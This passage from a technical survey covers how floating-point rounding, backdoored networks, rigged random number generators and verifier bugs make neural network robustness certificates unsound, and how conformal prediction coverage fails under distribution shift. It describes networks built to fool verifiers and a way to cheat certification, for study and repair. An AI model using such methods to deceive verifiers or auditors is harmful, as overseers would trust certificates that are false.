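One pair of networks behaves differently depending on numerical precision. Three others, Order1 to Order3, are sensitive to the order of addition and are increasingly hard for verifiers. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of hardware (a processor or a graphics card) and two batch sizes (one or ten images). Order1 misbehaved in five environments, Order2 in one and Order3 in none. With PyTorch on the graphics card, Order1 misbehaved on single images but worked normally on batches of ten.

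The table shows how eight verifiers did on the first 100 test images. "Caught" means the verifier certified none of them, which is the right result for a network with a backdoor.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Zombori's backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three set-ups) | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught (64-bit only; no 32-bit test) |
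| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | solver error |

The results on Order2 are the most worrying, because its backdoor was triggered on a real machine and half the verifiers missed it. Szász and colleagues attribute the other half's success to luck, such as wider ranges that happened to include the bad output. The precision test gave 64-bit verifiers a network that misbehaves at 32 bits, and the 32-bit verifier one that misbehaves at 64 bits. It is less informative, because matching the verifier's precision to the deployed network's would fix the problem. No tested machine triggered Order3's backdoor, but a practically sound verifier would have to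 account for one that does.

The researchers designed all of these networks to deceive, so the study shows that such failures are possible but does not estimate how often they occur in ordinary networks. The detectors contain enormous weights that anyone inspecting the network would notice, though the researchers suggest ways to spread them over several layers. They also cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced adversarial inputs just by reordering a network's operations.

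### Lipschitz certificates on ordinary networks

Murray offers better evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. The study concerns Lipschitz certificates, the kind that LipNeXt produces. Let the margin be the gap between the winning score and a competitor's, and let L be the proved limit on how much it changes per unit of change in the input. The input is robust within distance ε if

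margin > L × ε

for every competitor. L usually overstates how fast the margin really changes, so these certificates have some slack, and it was not obvious whether rounding could break them. Murray tested a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that computes with exact fractions. The only rounding left was in the network.

Despite the slack, Murray found false certificates on all three image networks tested. At 32 bits, their radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. At 64 bits, the radii were around 10⁻¹⁵. At 16 bits, they were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than at 32 bits.

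A second search, using ordinary test images and the radii at which researchers normally evaluate these networks (such as 0.3 for MNIST), found no false certificates. The search was not exhaustive, so it could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are very small and most certificates have enough margin to absorb them.

That changed when Murray altered the weights. Adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and cancelling it in the output layer, leaves L unchanged and makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, so a certifier that assumes real numbers cannot detect the change. In floating point, the large numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false.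 Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certificates issued.

Murray's corrected condition is

computed margin − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the certified input, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε. The proof goes from the computed margin at the certified input to the exact margin there, at a cost of E₁. It then moves to the other input in exact arithmetic, at a cost of L × ε, and returns to the computed margin, at a cost of E₂. The step in the middle has to use exact arithmetic because the rounded network can jump between two inputs however close they are, so no L exists for it. To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier works through the layers, adding each layer's new rounding error to the most by which the layer can magnify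 earlier errors. It also has to check that no number grows too large for the format.

At 32 bits, the correction reduced the share of certified test images from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, from 83.65% to 82.16% on Fashion MNIST, and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the CIFAR-10 network with a 64-bit run of itself gave tighter error bounds and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. The certifier rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

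It also certified nothing at 16 bits, even on the unaltered networks. The bounds are useful only if n × u is far below one, where n is the number of terms in a sum and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so n × u is about 0.0002 at 32 bits but 1.5 at 16 bits. This limitation is serious because many large models run at 16 bits or fewer. Some chips reduce the error by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding up the products at 32 bits. Murray leaves extending the bounds to such hardware for later work.

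### Repairs for verifiers

Outward rounding is the standard way to account for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. Verifiers can also widen their ranges further to allow for rounding in the network, but the extra width builds up from layer to layer. Murray measured the effect with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards. In its 32-bit mode, GPUPoly verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five networks. With a more lenient variant, which undercounts the rounding, the share of images verified on CIFAR-10 still fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. Murray counts DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point networks, but Szász and colleagues' proofs imply that this cannot hold in general if the hardware may add numbers in any order.

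Another option is to fix the order of addition and have the verifier use the same order, which Proposition 6.1 shows is enough for bound propagation. The verifier then needs the precision, the rounding rule and every detail of how the machine schedules its sums. The operator also can't freely switch libraries or even change the batch size, because either can change the order and invalidate the proof.

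Murray's condition does not depend on the order of operations, because its error bound for a sum of products holds for any order. But it assumes that each operation follows the floating-point standard, which specialised chips and merged operations may not. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that issues the certificates has not been checked this way.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem because it stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, and sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order as long as they fit in the available digits. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to achieve soundness in practice, since the rounding error has a known limit. However, the user has to convert the network first, and the proof then applies to the converted version. An integer-only form of randomized smoothing also exists, but Voráček and Hein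 point out that it does not cover some modern designs, such as transformers, and that its certificates are only approximate.

### Noise and randomness in smoothing

Voráček and Hein found that rounding can break randomized smoothing's guarantee when noise is added to the image, even though the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. Their smallest example has a single pixel and a base classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input exactly. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. In floating point it returns 1 for practically all noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certifies the answer 1 within a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. The value 0 is within that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but its smoothed answer is 0.

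The proof of the smoothing guarantee assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. Floating-point addition leaves a trace of each original pixel value in the last digits of the noisy one. Each trace is faint, but they add up over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Voráček and Hein could change a typical image by at most 2/255 in each value so that a noisy copy of the original had only about two chances in ten million of also being a possible noisy copy of the changed image.

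They used this to build a two-class classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images could cheat a certification agency this way, much as car makers cheated on diesel emissions tests.

Their repair draws each noisy value directly instead of adding noise to a stored number. For images, whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, it draws whole numbers with probabilities calculated to very high precision. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius drops to 0.6, which is correct. Ordinary networks lose almost no certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with noise level 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for the standard method. The flaw had therefore probably had little effect on certificates for ordinary networks.

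The repair adds little time if the same noise is used for all images, raising the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Using fresh noise for each image raises it to 31.70 seconds, and on ImageNet from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Inputs that are not whole numbers need a more complicated version of the repair. The base classifier must also answer each query independently of earlier ones, and the computer must have a source of fair coin tosses.

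In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) rigged the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. The generator produces 64-bit integers, which another routine turns into Gaussian noise, using one bit to choose the sign. One attack forced the sign to be positive, so the noise only ever raised pixel values. Among the CIFAR-10 images that kept their label, 18% got a certified radius more than twice the correct one, and in the worst case it was 81 times too large. A milder attack, which changed the sign less often, more than doubled the radius for 5% of images.

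At their default settings, the standard randomness tests from the US standards agency NIST did not detect the attacks. The attacker needs access to the victim's software or cloud service, which would also allow other damage. Dahiya and colleagues reply that such sabotage has happened before, citing a generator with a US National Security Agency backdoor that the security company RSA used in its cryptography library. Their experiments concern sabotaged generators and do not suggest that ordinary ones distort certificates.

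### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

A verifier can also be unsound because of an ordinary programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to difficult problems. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the result of a bug. At a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image-recognition tasks, and the organisers later found these proofs unsound.

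Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong label at chosen points and the right label almost everywhere else nearby. They then discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, leaving 206. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these problems must be wrong.

Three well-known verifiers reported false proofs. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported proofs for all nine in one of their two modes. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of 30 problems on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither could handle two of those three networks.

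Zhou and colleagues traced the first two failures to a library that both verifiers use. Its code for a layer that averages neighbouring values treated the averaged blocks as if they never overlapped. The developers have since corrected the error. Checking one verifier against the other would not have revealed it, because both had the same error. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

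The annual competition now includes problems of this kind. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that five of the 13 tools gave no incorrect results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. These counts overstate the number of false proofs because they include cases where a tool failed to supply a required counterexample.

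The organisers also had to decide what counts as a counterexample when computers round their arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as right. In 2026 the input had to meet its limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so the verdict on a borderline case may still depend on how the network is run.

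## Exchangeable data and the coverage of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method in the supply-chain example, guarantees how often a system's answers are right over many inputs, not whether any single answer is right. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a poor one, and for any data distribution. But it requires new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, and in practice they often are not.

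### The rank argument

Data are exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose someone deals ten cards from a shuffled deck. If the first card is an ace, the second is less likely to be one, so the cards are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because every order of the same ten cards is equally likely. Each item in exchangeable data also has the same distribution when taken alone, so the tenth card is as likely to be an ace as the first. A trend over time breaks exchangeability, because later items have a different distribution from earlier ones.

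Split conformal prediction, the most common version, needs a trained classifier, a calibration set of labelled examples left out of training, and a score that measures how badly a label fits an input. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. Another, called APS (for "adaptive prediction sets"), adds up the probabilities of all labels from the most likely down to the one in question.

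With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 examples.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The output contains the true label if the true label's score is at or below the threshold. If the new example and the 99 calibration examples are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (ignoring ties). It is at or below the threshold if it is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90/100. In general, with n calibration scores and an allowed miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

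Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer. The argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, but an inaccurate classifier needs larger sets to reach the same coverage. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the data are independent, long-run coverage with a single calibration set of 99 examples typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

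The proof uses exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely. Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the threshold, the 90th smallest of 99 scores, is 0.9 on average. If the new data are harder for the classifier and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, only 0.9/1.5 = 60% of them fall below the threshold. A larger calibration set would not help, because it would bring the threshold closer to 0.9 and the coverage closer to 60%. A shift does not always reduce coverage. If the new scores ran only from 0 to 0.75, coverage would be 100%, but the sets would be larger than necessary.

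### Eight prediction tasks during the pandemic

Lee studied a much larger loss in real data. The eight tasks were to fill in fields of sales records, such as the payment terms or the shipping point. The classifier, LightGBM, builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Lee trained it on records from before February 2020, calibrated it on those from the following months, and tested it on those from after July 2020. Lee repeated this with 50 models per task to average out chance differences between models.

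The table shows mean coverage on records from February to July 2020 that Lee kept out of the calibration set, and on later records. The last column shows the most important feature's share of the model's total reliance on its input features.

| Task | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 | Loss (points) | Top feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
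| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

Some of these means average over models with very different coverage. For the sales group, half of the models covered at most 0.5% of cases. For the shipping point, half still covered about 90% or more, while others covered far fewer.

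Coverage for the sales group was below the 90% target even in the earlier period. Lee attributes this to the group's 459 possible labels, but the theorem holds for any number of labels. A shift in the data within those months is a more likely cause, since Lee calibrated on the first half of the records and measured coverage on the second.

Lee also ran the experiment on pre-pandemic data, training on 2018 and testing on the second half of 2019. No task lost more than 2 points, so ordinary change over a few months does not explain the collapse.

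Tasks whose models relied heavily on one feature tended to lose the most coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The models for shipping condition and sales group relied on the sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the test records had appeared in training. The models still gave answers, and on the three worst tasks they became more confident on average. Their prediction sets shrank while coverage collapsed, so a user would have taken the small sets as a sign of certainty. The sales-office model also relied heavily on one feature but lost almost no coverage. Lee attributes this to its reliance on a sales organisation code whose values mostly stayed in use. Its coverage had also started far above the target.

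Eight tasks from one dataset and one event are weak evidence for a general rule. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. The number of possible labels also correlates with the loss, at 0.74, and eight tasks are too few to separate the two explanations. Lee therefore added eight outside datasets. Over all 16 tasks, the correlation was 0.85, and the number of labels had no visible effect of its own. But four of the added datasets were controls with no real shift. Among the other four, coverage fell by 81.8 points on a forest-cover dataset, where the model relied heavily on one feature. Coverage also fell by an average of 15.9 points on a dataset of network attacks, although the top feature there had a share of only 21.1%.

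The pattern also depends on the type of model. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests, which average many independently built trees, and 0.43 for small neural networks. Switching from LightGBM to CatBoost, a similar program, reduced the loss for the shipping condition from 71.6 points to 1.1 but increased the loss for the shipping point from 18.5 to 61.8. The data shifted the same way for both programs, so knowing how the data changed is not enough to predict the loss.

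Retraining the models every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points for the shipping condition and 15.5 for the payment terms, but only from 0% to 2.2% for the sales group. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the gains is statistically significant after correction for testing three tasks.

### Milder shifts in images and text

Changes much smaller than a pandemic can also break the guarantee. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) ran the first large-scale test on image classifiers. They calibrated several families of neural networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs whose makers followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Coverage fell below the 90% target for every model. In a separate test with a 99% target, a standard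 network reached only 97%, so it missed the correct label about three times as often as the user had allowed. Its average prediction set grew from 32 labels to 51 because the network was less certain about the new photographs, but this was not enough to keep coverage at 99%.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested 16 language models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several. The models were older open ones, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A newer model that does about equally well in every subject might lose less coverage, but the theorem would not guarantee this.

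A change of hospital can cause a distribution shift because hospitals do not all record the same measurements. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studied this with GOSSIS, a dataset of intensive-care patients. Standard conformal prediction reached its 90% target overall, but coverage was only 82% for a group of patients with few missing values, a shortfall that a hospital would have missed if it checked only the overall figure.

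### Averages that hide a class

The 90% in the theorem is marginal coverage, an average over all cases. Conditional coverage is coverage within a particular group, such as patients with one disease. If the sets always miss a class that makes up a tenth of all cases and always cover the rest, marginal coverage is exactly 90%.

Conditional coverage can be poor even without shift. Kasa and Taylor also tested classifiers on PlantNet, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for 11% of the images. Marginal coverage was 90%, but between 43% and 74% of the species had lower coverage, depending on the network and the score. Some of these shortfalls must be due to chance, because the rarer species had only about four test images each.

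In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated three vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same thousand categories. These models match images with text, so they can classify a picture from a list of category names without any training on those categories. Marginal coverage was about 86% for all three, slightly below the 90% target. But 10–12% of the categories had less than 70% coverage, and the worst had none. Sharma and Dutta allowed for chance in these low figures, but almost no category would fall below 70% with 50 sketches each if the true coverage of every category were 90%.

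Coverage was low mainly in categories where the model often mislabeled the sketches. For CLIP, a category's coverage had a rank correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on its sketches but only 0.14 with accuracy on its original photographs, so accuracy on the photographs was a poor predictor of which categories would have low coverage.

Mondrian conformal prediction, a standard remedy, calibrates each class separately. It guarantees coverage for every class whose new examples are exchangeable with the old ones. On ordinary photographs, it raised the worst class's coverage from about 20% to just over 50%. With few examples per class, some measured values will fall below 90% by chance. On sketches, it hardly changed the share of classes with coverage below 70%, because the thresholds that worked for photographs were almost unrelated to those that sketches required. Raising the overall target to 99.9%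 still left CLIP's worst class with 31% coverage, and the average set then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

Separate calibration can work better with other shifts. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that it raised coverage of the worst class from 19.2% to 86.4% when classifiers calibrated on clip art were applied to photographs. When a system for recognising human actions was applied to a dataset recorded with a different sensor, marginal coverage was only about 50%, and separate calibration left coverage of the worst class near zero. In a shift from sketches to photographs with 345 classes, coverage of the worst class rose from 45.6% to 61.7%, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0% and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. The old thresholds did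 not show in advance which result to expect.

### Why per-class coverage needs new labels

Han and colleagues proved that new data without labels, though often plentiful, are not in general enough to reset the thresholds.

Suppose half of the new photographs from a wildlife camera are sharp and half are blurred. The score for "fox" is always below 0.3 on the sharp ones and above 0.8 on the blurred ones. A threshold of 0.3 covers every fox if all the foxes are in sharp photographs, but the threshold has to be above 0.8 if half of them are in blurred ones. The unlabelled photographs and the old labelled data look the same in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must give the same sets in both. To be safe, it has to include "fox" for many blurred photographs. If the foxes are all in sharp ones, those added labels make the sets larger without covering any more foxes.

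Outputting every possible label would guarantee coverage without any new data, but the sets would be useless. The theorem therefore concerns how large the sets must be to guarantee coverage, and it also holds for methods that make random choices. It applies when the relation between inputs and labels may change in any way. If the user knows that only the class frequencies have changed, the old per-class thresholds remain valid, because the distribution of scores within each class is unchanged.

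Otherwise someone has to label new examples. Han and colleagues calculated how many are needed to guarantee 90% coverage for all classes at once, with 95% confidence. If a class has m labelled examples, the probability that all of their scores fall below the level needed for 90% coverage is about 0.9ᵐ. Until this probability is very small, even the highest observed score might be too low a threshold, so the method has to include the class in every set. With 60 classes, each class needs at least 74 labelled examples, or 4,440 in all. If the examples arrive at random, getting 74 from a class that makes up one case in a thousand requires labelling about 74,000 cases.

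Even then the sets are large. On an action-recognition dataset with 60 classes, where the people in the new recordings differed from those in the old ones, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration when both used the same 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149. Ordinary calibration lacks this guarantee and can be worse than keeping the old thresholds. With 19 new labels per class, its coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 75.7%, compared with 79.3% under the old thresholds. It needed about 42 labels per class to match them.

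New labels restore the guarantee only for data exchangeable with the newly labelled examples, so another shift would require another round of labelling.

### Shift that the system causes

In the cases so far, outside causes changed the data. A robot among people can also change the data through its own actions, because people react to what it does.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal prediction to steer a simulated car past pedestrians. A program predicts each pedestrian's path, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The scores on recorded paths give a radius around the predicted position that will contain the pedestrian with a chosen probability. The car then plans a route whose distance from each predicted position is at least the required distance plus this radius.

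To make the whole trip safe with probability 1 − δ, the method divides δ equally among the time steps. With 20 steps and δ = 5%, each step may fail with probability at most 0.25%. The rank rule then needs at least 399 recorded paths to give a finite radius.

The proof assumes that the car's actions do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is approximately true if the car drives so cautiously that people have no reason to react. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise says that the effect is usually small when the safety margins are conservative. This is reasonable for a slow car that keeps its distance, but a planner designed to save time may make the car drive faster or closer to people.

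*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as circular. The car's plan depends on the radius, the radius depends on how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour depends on the plan. Data on how people cross in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with data on how they cross when the car accelerates. Collecting new data under the new plan changes the radius, which changes the plan again.

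They solve this by limiting how far each change of plan can shift the pedestrians' paths. They assume that if the controls change by at most d at any time step, no pedestrian's position changes by more than β × d. After measuring the radius under the current plan, they add β × d to it before adopting the next plan. If β is 0.4 metres per unit of acceleration and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.5 units, the radius grows by 0.2 metres. They repeat these steps, collecting new data each time.

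This replaces one assumption, that people do not react, with two others. The engineer must know a starting radius that is already safe and limits on how strongly people react, which determine β. Recorded paths cannot establish such a limit, because a stronger reaction may not have occurred yet. The limit also requires people to react smoothly. Someone deciding whether to cross may go if the car is slightly slower and wait if it is slightly faster, so a tiny change in the car's plan can completely change the person's path.

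*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) uses simulation instead. The program makes a plan, simulates how a crowd would respond to it, recalculates the radius from the simulated paths, and plans again. The radius is valid for real people only if they react to the robot as the simulated people do. Also, unless the plan stops changing, the robot carries out a different plan from the one in the last simulation.

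### Repairs and their new assumptions

Several other methods try to preserve coverage when exchangeability fails, but each needs some other condition or guarantees something weaker.

One approach gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data. Suppose 80% of the calibration images come from daytime and 20% from night, but the two are equally common in use. Each daytime image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night image 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the threshold is calculated from the weighted scores. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this restores coverage under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. The proof requires the correct weights. If the new data include inputs of a kind that the calibration set lacks, such as images taken in fog, no weighting of the old examples can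 represent them.

Lin and colleagues explain that accurate weights are practically impossible to estimate directly for text, because there are too many possible prompts. Their method converts each question into a list of 384 numbers intended to represent its meaning. It then trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones and derives the weights from the classifier's outputs. In the tests on pairs of subjects, this raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets modestly larger. The method requires a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. The loss of coverage is provably small only if questions with similar lists of numbers also have similar distributions of scores.

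Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues took another approach in 2023 and proved a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost. The weights are fixed in advance, and the result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ × dᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration example i divided by the total weight of all the calibration examples and the new example. The term dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after swapping example i with the new example. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds.

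In the earlier example, with scores from 0 to 1 in calibration and from 0 to 1.5 in use, each dᵢ is 1/3. With 99 equally weighted examples, each wᵢ is 1/100, so the bound is 90% − 33% = 57%, close to the actual 60%. The theorem assumes nothing about the shift, but the user has to know the distances to compute the bound. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate them without the true answers for the new data. Giving more weight to recent examples reduces the loss of coverage if the data drift gradually, but the user must have reason to believe that they do.

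In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) use unlabelled data to estimate the loss of coverage. Their method relies on optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. The true label's score is unknown for each new input, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the possible labels. This limits the distribution of true scores and hence the loss of coverage. When the lowest and highest scores are far apart, as they often are, these limits are not very informative. They got tighter limits by drawing random labels, some uniformly and some according to the classifier's probabilities. The tighter limits held in most of their tests but are not guaranteed.

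Their main bound also applies to the average loss over all targets from 0% to 100%, not to the loss at the user's chosen target. In the example with scores up to 1.5, the average loss is about 17 points, but the loss at the 90% target is 30. They use the bounds mainly to choose weights for the calibration examples, but lowering an upper bound on the loss does not always lower the loss itself.

A related method, Conf-OT, uses optimal transport to adjust the scores themselves. When Sharma and Dutta applied it to the sketches, marginal coverage rose from about 86% to 89–90%, but coverage in the worst category stayed at zero.

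Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, corrects itself during use. After each prediction, the program learns the true answer and updates the miss rate that it uses to set the threshold:

next rate = current rate + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is a small step size. With α = 10%, each miss lowers the rate by 0.9γ, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1γ. The two effects balance when one set in ten misses. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% however the data change, without any assumption of exchangeability.

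The method needs prompt and correct feedback. It also guarantees less. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that such methods give up the guarantee at each time step in exchange for long-term coverage. A system could have 90% coverage over ten equally busy days by covering every case on the first nine and none on the tenth, so the long-term figure would not protect someone who encountered the robot on the tenth day. Long-term coverage also does not ensure that the sets are informative, since a program could reach 90% by outputting all labels nine times out of ten and no labels the tenth time.

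Lee tried adaptive inference on the three supply-chain tasks that had lost the most coverage. It raised coverage by 47.5 percentage points for the shipping condition, 60.0 for the payment terms and 71.8 for the sales group. However, the prediction sets for the sales group contained between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible labels. Lee judged only the shipping-condition predictions still usable, and their sets contained about 30% of the 45 labels.

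## Known smoothness, dynamics and data in safe reinforcement learning

Adaptive conformal inference uses its mistakes to correct itself, which is tolerable when a mistake is a missed label. When a program controls an insulin pump or a walking robot, even one mistake may be unacceptable. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions) by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the program never, or almost never, tries an unsafe action while learning.

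A reinforcement learning program has to judge whether an action is safe before trying it. Its own experience covers only what it has already tried, so a proof of safety needs outside knowledge. That knowledge may be a limit on how sharply results change between similar actions, a model of how the system moves, or reliable records of a policy already in use.

### How SafeOpt extends a safe region

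Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm that relies on smoothness, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They tested it on synthetic data, movie recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Other researchers have since used versions of it to tune robots and deep brain stimulation.

Suppose an engineer wants to tune one setting x of a controller. The performance f(x) is unknown, each measurement of it is noisy, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least some threshold h. The engineer must know at least one safe setting at the start. SafeOpt then repeats these steps:

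1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model gives every setting an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured settings and larger far from them.
2. Draw a band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). The factor β must be large enough that f stays inside the band at every setting and in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Take the lower edge of the band, ℓ(x), at each setting already classed as safe. Class a new setting x′ as safe if ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that f can change per unit change in the setting.
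4. Among the safe settings, find those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region if they turn out well.
5. Try whichever of these has the widest band.

If the threshold is 1, the lower edge at some safe setting is 1.4 and L is 2, every setting within 0.2 of it also counts as safe. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ ℓ(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ h.

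The first inequality requires a correct L, and the second requires f to be inside the band. If β is too small, f may be below the band's lower edge, and the algorithm may then try an unsafe setting.

### The norm inside β

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that provably works and that a computer can evaluate:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

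The second term depends on the noise and the measured settings. R limits how large the noise tends to be, λ is the noise variance assumed by the Gaussian process, I is the identity matrix, and K is a table of kernel values. The kernel function describes how closely the model links the values of f at two settings. It is typically 1 for a setting paired with itself and falls towards 0 as the settings move apart.

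The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of the unknown function f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that the kernel generates. The norm measures how large and how rough f is, so the same drop over a shorter distance requires a larger norm. For example, if f equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another, and the kernel value for the pair is k, then the norm is at least √(2/(1 − k)). This minimum is about 1.4 when the settings are far apart and k is close to 0, and 10 when they are so close that k is 0.98.

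Without noise, R is 0 and β equals the norm. The engineer therefore needs to know how rough f is everywhere, including at settings nobody has tried, before using the algorithm to identify safe settings. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Some can be used to estimate the norm numerically, but only from below, and safety requires an upper limit.

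### Violations with a guessed β

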